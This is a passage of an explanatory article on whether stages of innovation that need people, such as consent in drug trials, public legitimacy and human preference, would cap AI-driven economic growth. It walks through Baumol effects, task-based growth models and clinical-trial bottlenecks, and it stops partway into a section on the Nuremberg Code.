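# Whether some stages of innovation must stay human through consent, legitimacy or human subjects

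## The dispute and its terms

Innovation turns ideas into products and practices that people use, and economists regard it as the main source of lasting growth in rich countries. That growth has been steady and slow. Trend growth of income per head in the world's leading economy has never exceeded three percent a year, according to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023). Some researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to bring explosive growth, roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. Many economists expect far less, partly because a few stages of innovation would still need people: volunteers who consent to take an untested drug, officials and voters who approve a project, and customers who accept the result. The dispute is about how much those stages could slow growth once machines do the rest.

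### An invented medicine

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an AI system designs a kidney disease medicine in one day instead of the four years human chemists would have needed. Volunteers then take it in trials that last six years, a regulator spends a year reviewing the results, and doctors and patients take three more years to adopt it. This sequence, from an idea through testing, approval and adoption to wide use, is called the innovation pipeline. AI makes the design stage more than a thousand times faster, but it shortens the whole pipeline by less than a third, from fourteen years to ten.

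Throughput is the number of projects a stage completes in a given time, and latency is the time one project takes to pass through it. If a country's clinics finish fifty trials a year and each trial lasts six years, three hundred trials are running at any moment. Doubling the clinics and volunteers raises throughput to a hundred trials a year but leaves latency at six years. Low throughput wastes ideas. If AI laboratories send a thousand candidate drugs a year to clinics that can finish fifty trials, most of the candidates wait in a queue or are never tested. Where capacity is ample, long latency delays every medicine but does not reduce the number that arrive each year. It lowers the rate of progress only where the next design depends on the result of the last trial.

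### The Baumol effect

Costs in an economy follow the same pattern as time in the pipeline. The Baumol effect, which the American economist William Baumol described in the 1960s, is the tendency of activities whose productivity grows slowly to take a rising share of cost and to hold back overall growth. The standard illustration is a string quartet. A Beethoven quartet still takes four players and about as many minutes as it did when he wrote it, while an hour of factory work now produces many times more. The players' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would leave for other jobs, so the concert becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

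In a simple example, a household's purchases take 90 hours of work on goods and 10 hours of live music. Every hour costs the same, and the household always wants goods and music in the same proportion.

| Productivity in goods | Hours for goods | Hours for music | Music's share of cost | Baskets per hour worked, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 times higher | 9 | 10 | 53% | 5.3 |
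| 100 times higher | 0.9 | 10 | 92% | 9.2 |
| Without limit | 0 | 10 | 100% | 10 |

However good the factories become, output per hour can never rise more than tenfold. That limit depends on the fixed proportion, because a household content with recordings would buy fewer concerts as their price rose, and the ceiling would lift. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) applies similar reasoning to software, which is about 2 percent of the American economy, so even free software would boost output but bring nothing like endless growth.

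The Gradient describes a hypothetical science in which AI summarises the papers but people still move fluids between test tubes by hand, so the manual work sets the pace. A good enough robot could do that work, but steps that no robot can take over set harder limits on the pace of research.

### Why a stage may need a person

A human-only stage is one that a person must perform or undergo, however capable machines become, for as long as the requirement stands. The reason for the requirement determines how it can end.

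Before the kidney medicine's trial begins, each volunteer must give informed consent, a voluntary agreement to take part after learning what the trial involves. An AI system can explain the risks and check that she has understood them, but if it also answers for her, she has not consented. The requirement that she answer for herself is constitutive, meaning that it follows from what consent is, so no legislature can change it. Consent would be needed less often if a laboratory model predicted drugs' effects well enough to replace some trials. A state could also stop requiring consent, but its trials would then go ahead without consent, not with consent supplied by a machine.

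The regulator's approval may need an official's signature because a statute requires one. This legal requirement ends when lawmakers change the rule, and a firm may escape it earlier by moving to a country without it. A patient may want a human doctor to prescribe the medicine. This is a preference requirement, which lawmakers cannot repeal and which lasts as long as enough people feel that way. It can fade as people get used to the alternative or as the human version becomes expensive, and it can return after an accident.

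In practice, a stage often stays human for a mix of these reasons. The Gradient cites the drivers of the London Underground, who earn close to twice the national median. They have stayed even though a train journey does not inherently require a driver and the technology to replace them, at least in part, has existed for decades.

Public approval is harder to classify. A decision has legitimacy when the people subject to it have reason to accept it as binding, and perceived legitimacy when they do accept it. Patients might accept the verdict of an automated regulator they had no good reason to trust, or refuse a medicine that careful officials had properly approved. If people have reason to accept a public decision only when humans answerable to them made it, then a human official is a constitutive requirement. If accurate decisions and a right of appeal are enough, the official holds the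 post only by law or preference and could be replaced.

### The sceptical position

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out a widely discussed version of the sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They distinguish invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use the methods), adoption (a person or firm deciding to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process by which use spreads). Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in methods need not produce a sudden change in the economy.

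Much of their evidence concerns limits that happen to be human but need not be. The hospital software company Epic had a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Better testing could have caught the mistake, and a machine could do that testing. Factories waited nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station for the productivity gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself in a few hours, but the same kind of learning loop took more than two decades for self-driving cars, because safety limited how far each round could go. These cases are good evidence that diffusion has been slow, but weaker evidence about a world in which machines could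 also redesign the factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to describing a human-only stage when they argue that new scientific and social knowledge will often require experiments on people or organisations, "ranging from drug testing to economic policy". They argue that the social costs of such experiments set hard limits on the speed of learning, and that societies probably will not and should not let AI developers scale up the experiments rapidly. This is both a forecast and a recommendation, and a society that rejected the recommendation could loosen the limit.

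In a companion piece of September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they restated the thesis more simply. Many limits on the power of AI systems are, and should be, outside those systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Slow impact is therefore compatible with very fast progress in capabilities, and a new model, whether disappointing or impressive, should not change anyone's mind about the thesis. They also report that AI tends to speed up parts of a workflow that were not bottlenecks, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the actual bottlenecks in place. In a footnote, they concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. A later essay for the Knight institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, keeps the economic argument and again names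 building products, changing how organisations work and dealing with regulation as the obstacles.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with advanced AI but decline to predict what comes after it. They consider "superintelligence", as people usually conceive it, an incoherent idea. They also expect that a human who had to approve every decision of a machine would, in most settings, either approve decisions without scrutiny or lose out to a less safe competitor, so their case does not depend on such a reviewer.

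Some evidence from ordinary economic growth supports their emphasis on what happens after the idea. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study of more than four decades of American business data by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who found that firms were getting at least as many ideas per research dollar as before and were still turning them into growth. Trends common to all firms were dragging growth down. Many more ideas from AI might therefore do little by themselves. The candidate causes of the drag, such as slower spread of ideas between firms and an ageing population, are mostly not human-only stages of innovation.

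### What limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has much higher hopes for AI but still accepts many of these limits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he considers "powerful AI", which he defines there and in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He then asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. More intelligence may help little when something else is scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.

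Amodei lists five factors that can limit progress in the same way. The outside world moves at its own speed, so experiments take time. Some questions need data that nobody has collected yet. Some systems are too complex to predict well. Humans impose constraints, and physical laws set bounds that no intelligence can pass. The human constraints he mentions include legal requirements on clinical trials, people's willingness to change their habits and the behaviour of governments. He adds that an aligned AI, one that acts as people intend, would not break laws or harm people to get round these constraints. At least two of the five factors apply to the kidney medicine. Volunteers have to agree to take part, and their kidneys then take years to respond, a delay that would remain even if everybody agreed at once.

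Unlike the sceptics, Amodei argues that a constraint that is hard in the short run may be overcome in the long run, because intelligence can also be used to loosen it. He imagines new in vitro methods for learning what once required live animals. If such methods also replaced human volunteers, they would shorten the trial stage without affecting anyone's right to refuse.

Some readers thought he underestimated the limits on progress, and others thought he overestimated them. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), praised much of the essay but expected slower progress because it saw human imperfections and existing institutions and laws as more binding than he did. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that he gave no reason why AI should stop near the level of the best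 humans when it could become far smarter, faster and more numerous. Another commenter on the essay thought he assumed more physical limits than would turn out to exist.

### The opposing reply

Those who expect explosive growth argue that the sceptics' lists mix what people happen to do today with what only people can do. Their case rests on general AI, meaning AI that, with robots for physical work, can do every task a person can do except be that person. Given general AI, machines would find patients for the kidney trial, explain it to them, make the tablets, draw the blood, watch for side effects, analyse the results and write the application. The volunteers would agree to take part, take the tablets and turn up. If two thousand volunteers each gave twenty hours, they would contribute 40,000 hours, about what twenty full-time employees work in a year. The role takes no training, and people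 whose jobs machines had taken over would have time for it.

On this view, legal and preference requirements are weaker still. A rule that delays ten good medicines may survive for decades, but if it delayed a thousand, patients and firms would have far more reason to fight it. Customers who insisted on a human would pay a rising price because of the Baumol effect, which would put pressure on the requirement. Investors could also put their money into chips, materials or energy, where innovation needs no human subjects. Slow diffusion in the past is not conclusive either. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but argues that AI need not therefore keep behaving like earlier technologies.

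Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, raised a related point in a published conversation with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* She granted that the last jobs to disappear would be in the most cautious fields, such as medicine and law. But she asked where explosive consequences might first appear, and feared that AI companies would apply AI almost exclusively to building better AI. Narayanan answered that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside those companies. Cotra worried most about harm, including harm from illegitimate uses that neither regulation nor customers' preferences restrain. She may well be right about that even if the economy as a whole does not grow explosively, since most of what people buy comes from outside AI laboratories.

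Sceptics answer that a small remainder can still be essential. The Gradient quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who argues that if we cannot automate all of invention, "we get no acceleration at all". Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, argues in Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* that automation never covers everything and keeps creating bottlenecks that only people can clear. But the size of the remainder still matters. If live music had taken one hour of the household's hundred, the ceiling in the example would have been a hundredfold, high enough that it might not constrain an economy for a long time. Working hours also don't measure elapsed time, and 40,000 hours of volunteers' time can still take six years to pass.

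So the disagreement is about the remainder. Past cases offer some evidence on how much work and calendar time the human requirement took once the stages around it became faster, how long it lasted when people had strong reasons to drop it, and whether those who wanted the product could get it without meeting the requirement.

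## How far a small human-only share can limit growth

Economists study the human-only share with models that split production into tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used such a model to treat AI as the latest in a long line of technologies that move tasks from people to machines. In their model, a few tasks left to people could hold growth back, but growth could explode if AI took over both production and research. Charles Jones and Tonetti built a richer version in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), fitted it to American data since 1950 and used it to simulate the coming decades.

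### How tasks combine into output

A production function turns the amounts of separate inputs into total output. Jones and Tonetti use this one:

Y = Z × [ Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, αᵢ is the weight of that task and Z is a general level of productivity. The symbol Σ adds up the terms for all the tasks. (The paper has an integral over a continuum of tasks, but a sum over a long list behaves in the same way.) Either people or machines can produce the output of a task:

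Yᵢ = (machine productivity × machines) + (human productivity × workers)

Within a task, a machine can replace a worker, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Aghion, Jones and Jones held the productivity of people and machines constant and took the pace of automation as given. Jones and Tonetti let productivity change separately for each task, so firms automate a task when machines can do it more cheaply than people.

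The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like the goods and live music in the household's basket. When σ is one or above, unlimited output of a single task makes total output unlimited. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and a task whose low output limits total output is called a weak link.

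Total output is limited because both exponents are negative. With σ = 0.3, the exponent inside the brackets is −7/3 and the one outside is −3/7. A task with an output of 1 adds 1 (times its weight) to the sum in the brackets. If its output rises to 10, it adds only 0.005 (times its weight), and if its output becomes infinite, it adds nothing. The terms for the tasks that have not improved stay the same, so the sum cannot fall below their total. Because the outer exponent is negative, this lower limit on the sum puts an upper limit on total output.

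### Five percent, worked by hand

Suppose an economy has a hundred equally weighted tasks, with one worker and an output of 1 in each. The sum in the brackets and total output are then both 1. If machines take over 95 of the tasks and perform them without limit, while five stay human, the sum falls to 0.05 and total output rises to 0.05^(−3/7) = 20^(3/7), or about 3.6. In general, output rises to 20^(σ/(1−σ)). Most of the gain comes early. If the machines were only ten times as productive as the workers they replaced, output would already be 3.5 times its starting level.

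This calculation leaves 95 workers idle. If they can join the other five, each human task has twenty workers and produces 20, so total output is twenty times as high, at about 72. The formula becomes 20^(1/(1−σ)). The household in the earlier example had σ = 0 and a human share of a tenth. Its ceiling was tenfold because the people who left the factories could become musicians; otherwise, the household would have gained nothing from free goods.

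Jones and Tonetti use the smaller formula when they discuss a permanent human share of 5 percent. But workers in their model can move between tasks, so a fixed workforce concentrates on fewer tasks, and an equation in their appendix has the larger exponent for this reason.

Both ceilings are very sensitive to σ. Each cell below gives the maximum rise in output if freed workers cannot move into the human tasks, then the maximum if they can.

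| Human-only share of tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 / 10 | 5 / 25 | 43 / 214 |
| 5% | 3.6 / 72 | 20 / 400 | 1,090 / 21,700 |
| 1% | 7 / 720 | 100 / 10,000 | 46,000 / 4.6 million |

Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 for σ based on studies of how easily capital substitutes for labour. One meta-analysis supports a mean of 0.3, and other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as an upper bound on σ because firms automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. They also note that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though a chip now carries 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. This is what one would expect if cheap computing cannot easily make up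 for a shortage of other things.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), researchers at Epoch AI, prefer higher values in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour and consider 0.7 realistic for consumers choosing between goods. If Jones and Tonetti are right about the upper bound, the capital and labour figures are too high for tasks. But that bound does not cover consumers' choices, and no estimate comes from an economy in which people did only a twentieth of the tasks. The formula alone therefore leaves the result very uncertain, and the table's range, from a doubling to a rise of several millionfold, fairly reflects that.

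The limit on growth also depends on how much work machines do at the start. The hand calculation begins with people doing everything, but Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81 percent of the tasks in American private business in 2023. Cutting the human share from 19 percent to 5 percent would put only about four times as many workers on each remaining task. Using labour's 2023 income share of 58 percent, their equations give a ceiling of about eight and a half times 2023 output, if the workforce and its skills stay the same.

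A ceiling limits how far output can rise but doesn't limit how fast it gets there. An economy growing by 20 percent a year, the lower end of the explosive range, would reach a ceiling of 3.6 times its initial output in about seven years, 8.5 times in about twelve and 72 times in about twenty-three. Growth could therefore be explosive for a time under any of these ceilings, but it could not remain so for a century.

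### Whether freed workers can enter the human stage

The larger formula fits trial staff best. Displaced workers can train as nurses and coordinators, and general AI would take over most of the work in those jobs anyway.

For trial participants, the answer depends on the trial. A vaccine trial mostly needs healthy people who might catch the infection, and people with more free time could enrol in large numbers. The kidney medicine needs people with kidney disease, and layoffs in other jobs do not increase their number. If a thousand candidate medicines compete for the same patients, the number of patients willing to take part is the limit and the smaller formula applies. For a rare disease, a few trials might enrol all the available patients. Researchers could learn more from each patient by comparing several medicines with one shared control group, which would raise the productivity of the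 human stage without adding people to it.

Freed labour cannot add voters, because everyone entitled to vote already has a vote, with or without a job. People who lose their jobs would have more time to read proposals, so a country could perhaps hold more referendums each year, but each voter would still have to decide on every question. An agency can hire more reviewers from among the displaced. But where a law requires the signature of one minister or a majority in one parliament, more staff can support the decision-makers but cannot add to their number.

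Both formulas describe throughput, or output per year. Neither includes latency, so they leave out any delay that more volunteers would not shorten.

### Three futures at two speeds

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the path towards these limits. In their full model, part of each year's output pays for research, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They set the model's numbers to match data in two ways. The first continues the trend in American private business since 1950, in which machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. The second lets machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. In both, people improve at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year.

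For each calibration they consider three possibilities for the last tasks.

| The last tasks | Calibration from private business | Calibration from computers |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 percent of tasks stay human for good | Growth rises for at least 75 years, then falls towards 0.5 percent a year | Growth accelerates but income stays finite, and growth ends up near 0.5 percent a year |
| Machines eventually take over every task | Growth eventually explodes | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
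| The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Growth climbs very slowly towards 19 percent a year | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

Equations that produce infinite income no longer describe anything real, but comparing the columns is still useful. In the calibration from private business, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the calibration from computers, growth starts at 4.2 percent a year and approaches 10 percent by 2040.

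This result supports the sceptics less than it may seem to, because human requirements become important to growth only if the optimists are right about how fast machines will take over tasks. If the slow calibration is right, a permanent human-only stage makes no visible difference for three generations. Growth is modest in that case because machines are slow to reach tasks that they will eventually be able to do. In the fast calibration, the human-only stage matters because it keeps income finite when it would otherwise become infinite within a few decades. Automation would be faster still with general AI, a single technology that takes over most of the remaining tasks within a few years, which neither calibration includes.

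Jones and Tonetti also estimate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks. Private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of capital and labour combined), or at least 57 percent with σ = 0.1. Even as machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, the remaining tasks limit output. The estimate shows the importance of weak links in general, but people still did those remaining tasks in 1950 mostly because the technology to automate them was missing, not because anyone's consent or approval was essential.

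Jones and Tonetti's candidates for permanently human work include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Of these, only sport clearly requires people, by its nature or because of a strong preference for them. A good enough robot could rewire the building, for example. They do not estimate how many tasks require a person for consent or legitimacy, and they chose the 3 percent figure to illustrate a possibility.

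They mark the March 2026 version as preliminary, describe the simulations as inherently speculative, and call their measurement of past automation "heroic". For that measurement, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle perform, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task at intervals over the decades. They averaged the answers with equal weights. When they halved the resulting automation rates, the estimated lead of machines over people in private business fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The slow calibration therefore depends heavily on a language model's estimates of past automation. The 0.5 percent for human improvement comes partly from introspection. They also keep σ fixed, which implies that an economy will depend on its weakest tasks as much in 2060 as it did in 1960,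 although people might by then have found ways of producing that need less of the scarce task.

### The ceiling on research

Innovation is only one part of the economy, and a human requirement might limit research more than it limits production. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory, firm or public institute that divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make as much progress as possible. Progress could mean a cheaper product or longer lives. His equation for the speed of progress is

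Speed of progress = ζ × Z^φ × [ Σ r(j)^θ ]^(1/θ)

Z is now the level already reached, r(j) is the output of research task j, and ζ is a constant. (He also uses an integral instead of the sum shown here.) The parameter θ equals (σ−1)/σ, and a negative θ means that research tasks are weak links. An earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ at about −1 (σ = 0.5) for the median field. That study used differences between people in research teams, so it is indirect evidence about machines.

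With θ = −1, machines that became infinitely productive at everything they do would multiply the speed of progress by one over the square of the human share of research costs. This is the ceiling on acceleration. Machines and other non-labour inputs now account for about a third of research spending, so the human share is about two thirds and the ceiling is about 2.25 times the current speed. If AI also took over a quarter of the human tasks, the human share would fall to a half and the ceiling would rise to 4 times. If it took over 90 percent of them, the human share would be one fifteenth and the ceiling 225 times. Jones uses a tenfold acceleration as his test of transformative AI. No matter how intelligent AI is, it would have to take over slightly more than half of what human researchers do to reach that level.

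These ceilings assume that the laboratory can use its savings on machines to buy more human work at the same price. Jones justifies assuming fixed prices by noting that research is only about 3 percent of the economy. That assumption is reasonable for hiring technicians, but less so for recruiting patients with a particular disease. If the human input cannot expand at all, the ceiling falls from one over the square of the human share to one over the share itself, so the 225-fold acceleration becomes fifteenfold and the fourfold one becomes twofold.

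Jones also points out that AI does not replace every research machine. If AI performed only half of the machine tasks, and microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings accounted for the rest, infinite intelligence would speed up progress by 44 percent. He adds that an initial acceleration fades where ideas get harder to find as a field advances. He expects large gains where thinking makes up nearly all the work, as in pure mathematics or software, and possibly modest ones where experiments are a large part of it, as in drug development.

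A human-only stage that prevented explosive growth could still allow a modest acceleration, which can matter a great deal. Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards after 150 years would be about fifty times what they are today.

### Explosive growth on the way to the ceiling

Those who expect explosive growth can accept a permanent human share of tasks and still argue that growth would be explosive before that share began to limit it. Erdil and Besiroglu call this a level effect, a single large rise in output without a lasting increase in the growth rate. If people keep a tenth of all tasks and σ is 0.5, output can rise a hundredfold. Growth would be explosive unless that rise took much longer than a decade or so.

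*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, an online post that summarises a longer paper, tests the idea by simulation. It starts from a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, in which the largest AI training run to date determines what fraction of tasks AI can perform, and a large enough run automates all of them. The post changes the model so that automation stops permanently once it reaches a set percentage of tasks.

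| Share of tasks left to people for good | Peak growth of world output per year | How long growth stays in double digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | Without end |
| 1% | 81% | 63 years |
| 5% | 71% | 47 years |
| 10% | 60% | 34 years |
| 20% | 44% | 14 years |
| 40% | 23% | 10 years |
| 60% | 12% | 5 years |
| 80% | 6% | Never reached |

On these numbers, growth would still peak in the explosive range even if people kept two fifths of all tasks. The slowest tasks limit growth in the long run, but an economy that leaves 5 percent of tasks to people would first have nearly fifty years of double-digit growth. This is a strong argument against the view that leaving one percent of work to people is enough to keep growth ordinary.

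It is weaker as a forecast. The simulations differ from those of Jones and Tonetti mainly in speed, because Davidson's model automates most of the economy within years of the first large effects, while Jones and Tonetti extend the pace of past automation. The post's tables vary the ceiling but not σ, and the hand calculation shows how much σ can change the total rise. The tables also treat the human tasks as a plain percentage. If the remaining 5 percent included a step that everything else had to wait for, such as a vote before any new factory could open, growth could be much slower than the table suggests.

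The post also examines tasks that AI can eventually do, but only with far more computing power. In one case, 30 percent of tasks need up to a billion times more computing power than the rest. Growth then peaks at 35 percent a year, and full automation comes 24 years after double-digit growth begins. A technical obstacle of that size slows the transition, but no tasks stay human permanently. A legal or preference requirement for human work that lasted 24 years and then lapsed would have a similar effect, so such a requirement need not be permanent to matter.

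Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge weaknesses in their version of the argument. The formula treats machines as infinitely productive, but if AI added only nine times the existing input to every task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They have no good evidence for the share of tasks that would stay human. The rise in output could also take so long that growth never became explosive. They consider this argument their least robust and rely more on models in which AI replaces labour almost everywhere.

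### Rules, preferences and work that growth does not need

The size of the human-only share, and how long it lasts, depend partly on law and taste. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation of AI training and use is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Their main reasons are that the gains from AI are enormous, that states compete militarily, and that training a system of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so controlling it would require ever closer surveillance. They cite England as a precedent. During the Industrial Revolution, it banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but workers, machines and blueprints still left the country from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

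The precedent concerns attempts to contain a technology, but most human-only stages work differently. A regulator that requires trials on consenting volunteers can enforce this by keeping a medicine off the market, without knowing what computers the company owns. Such a rule can survive in one large country without worldwide coordination, although it then limits progress only for the people it covers. Erdil and Besiroglu treat rules that require human supervision in courtrooms and hospitals as artificial bottlenecks that the value of AI would create pressure to relax. That is plausible for rules that require a human signature, but less so for rules that require consent.

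Erdil and Besiroglu think it very unlikely that a preference for human providers would block explosive growth. Such preferences exist: people still watch human chess players although computers play better. But the pair estimate that only 5 to 10 percent of current tasks would lose their value if machines did them. Even in their pessimistic case, with a quarter of tasks human-only and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one third, output rises eightfold. They note that this result assumes displaced workers can take up the human tasks. If workers can't move, output only doubles under the same formula. The assumption is reasonable for preferences, because workers who lose other jobs can add to the supply of human waiters and therapists. Erdil and Besiroglu's optimism applies less well to research participants and voters.

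Growth may not need all of the work that people keep. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale University economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in the amount of that work or in its marginal value. It is supplementary if output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays bounded. Restrepo suggests energy, food, logistics, science, decision making and national security as possible bottlenecks, and lists crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges among possible examples of supplementary work.

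He then shows that if computing power grows without limit and can reproduce every kind of work, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work permanently, but this does not limit growth, because human work and computing power then add to output separately. A country could insist on human judges and waiters forever and grow about as fast as one that did not.

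Restrepo's proof assumes that enough computing power can replace any human contribution, even the "human touch" of a therapist or doctor. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better machine diagnosis because it lacked that touch. This is a good challenge to a preference requirement but not to a constitutive one, since no amount of computing lets a machine give a volunteer's own consent. A strictly human-only task is therefore outside his theorem. His conclusion can still hold if the task is supplementary work, but it fails if the task is an unavoidable part of a bottleneck such as science. Because he counts decision making among the bottlenecks, it is especially important whether the roles of voters and officials are strictly human-only.

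Full automation does not make growth explode in Restrepo's model either, because he takes the growth of computing power as given. Output grows in step with computing power, and faster once machines also do the science. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, by contrast, richer economies invest more in machines, and this feedback makes growth explode.

### Growth in fields without a human-only stage

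In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky identified full automation as the weakest assumption in his blog series arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. If AI could do 99 percent of what scientific progress requires but could not, for example, obtain regulatory clearance for experiments, he found it plausible that the last one percent would greatly reduce growth. He conceded that his argument could hold if people kept some tasks, but only "quite a small and limited set". He also acknowledged that he had not shown how AI could avoid waiting for experiments to finish.

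He replies that the whole economy does not have to be automated. AI that fully automated progress in computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes might be enough. Better robots would build more solar panels and computers, which would run more AI, which would design better robots. None of these four fields needs human subjects, though mines and solar farms need land and usually someone's permission. If trials slow medicine down, investors can fund fields with faster returns.

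The objection to this reply is that people want more than computers and energy. Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which weak links limit progress within a field, and the slow fields then limit the economy because consumers cannot easily replace health care with more electronics. Suppose fields without a human-only stage account for 80 percent of spending and their output becomes unlimited, while output in the other fields stays the same. Total output can then rise only twofold if σ = 0.3, or fivefold if σ = 0.5.

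That calculation is too pessimistic about the slow fields. A human-only stage in medical innovation delays new medicines, but it does not stop robots from making existing ones, building clinics or caring for patients around the clock. Health care output could rise a great deal without a single new trial. Treatments for conditions that no existing medicine can cure would remain scarce, and people might value them increasingly as everything else became cheap. The limit is tighter where the human act is part of the service, as in live music, because every additional performance needs a person.

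Moving investment also changes which kind of growth is at stake. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that energy use, chip production and military strength could grow explosively even if human preferences held back measured output. They estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth would allow energy consumption to rise about a thousandfold, and that built-up land could expand roughly a hundredfold. Measured output depends on prices, so when computing becomes almost free, a vast increase in computing adds little to it. A country could therefore have a hundred times more computers and robots, which might make it more powerful and more dangerous, while its measured income grew far more slowly and its patients still waited for new medicines.

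## Drug trials and the consent of participants

A new medicine has to be tested in people, and they have to consent. Developing a drug takes at least a decade on average, and human testing accounts for 60 to 70 percent of that time, according to Swissinfo's *AI’s next pharma challenge*. Phase 1 trials give the drug to a small group, mainly to check its safety. Phase 2 trials look for signs that it works, and Phase 3 trials measure benefit and harm in groups large enough to satisfy regulators. Machines could, in principle, do most of the jobs in a trial.

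| Part of a trial | Why a person does it today | What could end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the drug | No model reproduces a human body well enough | A sufficiently accurate model |
| Agreeing to take part | Nobody else can give a person's own consent | Making the human test unnecessary, or testing without consent |
| Explaining the trial and answering questions | Habit, and caution about machines | AI that explains reliably |
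| Finding participants, giving doses, measuring, writing reports | Limits of present technology | AI and robots |
| Approving the plan and the results | Legal requirement | A change in the law |

### The work around the participants

Paperwork and administration take up about 45 percent of the time between the first phase of trials and the application for approval, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. If AI removed all of that work and nothing else changed, this stretch would go about 1.8 times as fast. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, announced a pilot scheme in which it receives data directly from trials as they run, with AstraZeneca and Amgen as the first partners. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's chief AI officer, estimates that this could cut total trial time by 20 to 40 percent. He is promoting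 the scheme, but the amount of paperwork makes his forecast plausible.

Recruitment also delays trials. Swissinfo cites studies in which enrollment problems made 80 percent of trials run significantly late. TrialGPT, a tool from the US National Institutes of Health, matches patients to trials almost as accurately as experts do and takes 40 percent less time. It can find eligible people sooner but can't increase the number who have the disease. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes Bijan Salehizadeh, a health care investor who fears that companies will use AI for statistics and document writing without changing the hard work of opening and running hundreds of trial sites. General AI would do that work too, so his worry is mainly about the next few years.

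Primack and Rychlewski also describe a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". AI has become good at proposing drug candidates, but these face the same obstacle in Phase 2 as any others, because researchers still have to show a benefit in large and varied groups of patients. Venture investors have put more than 40 billion dollars into AI drug companies this decade, but very few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase 2.

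As with the kidney medicine, part of the wait is biological. The American company Biogen tested its antibody litifilimab against two forms of the autoimmune disease lupus. It measured the main result after 24 weeks for the skin form and 52 weeks for the systemic form, according to BioSpace's *Biogen’s lupus bet offers mixed results*. Researchers could shorten the wait only if they found an earlier sign of benefit they trusted.

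### What consent law requires

Modern consent rules began with a criminal trial at Nuremberg, where American judges in 1947 convicted German doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Their judgment listed ten conditions for acceptable research, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and requires the legal capacity to give it. Read literally, this ruled out research on young children or unconscious patients.

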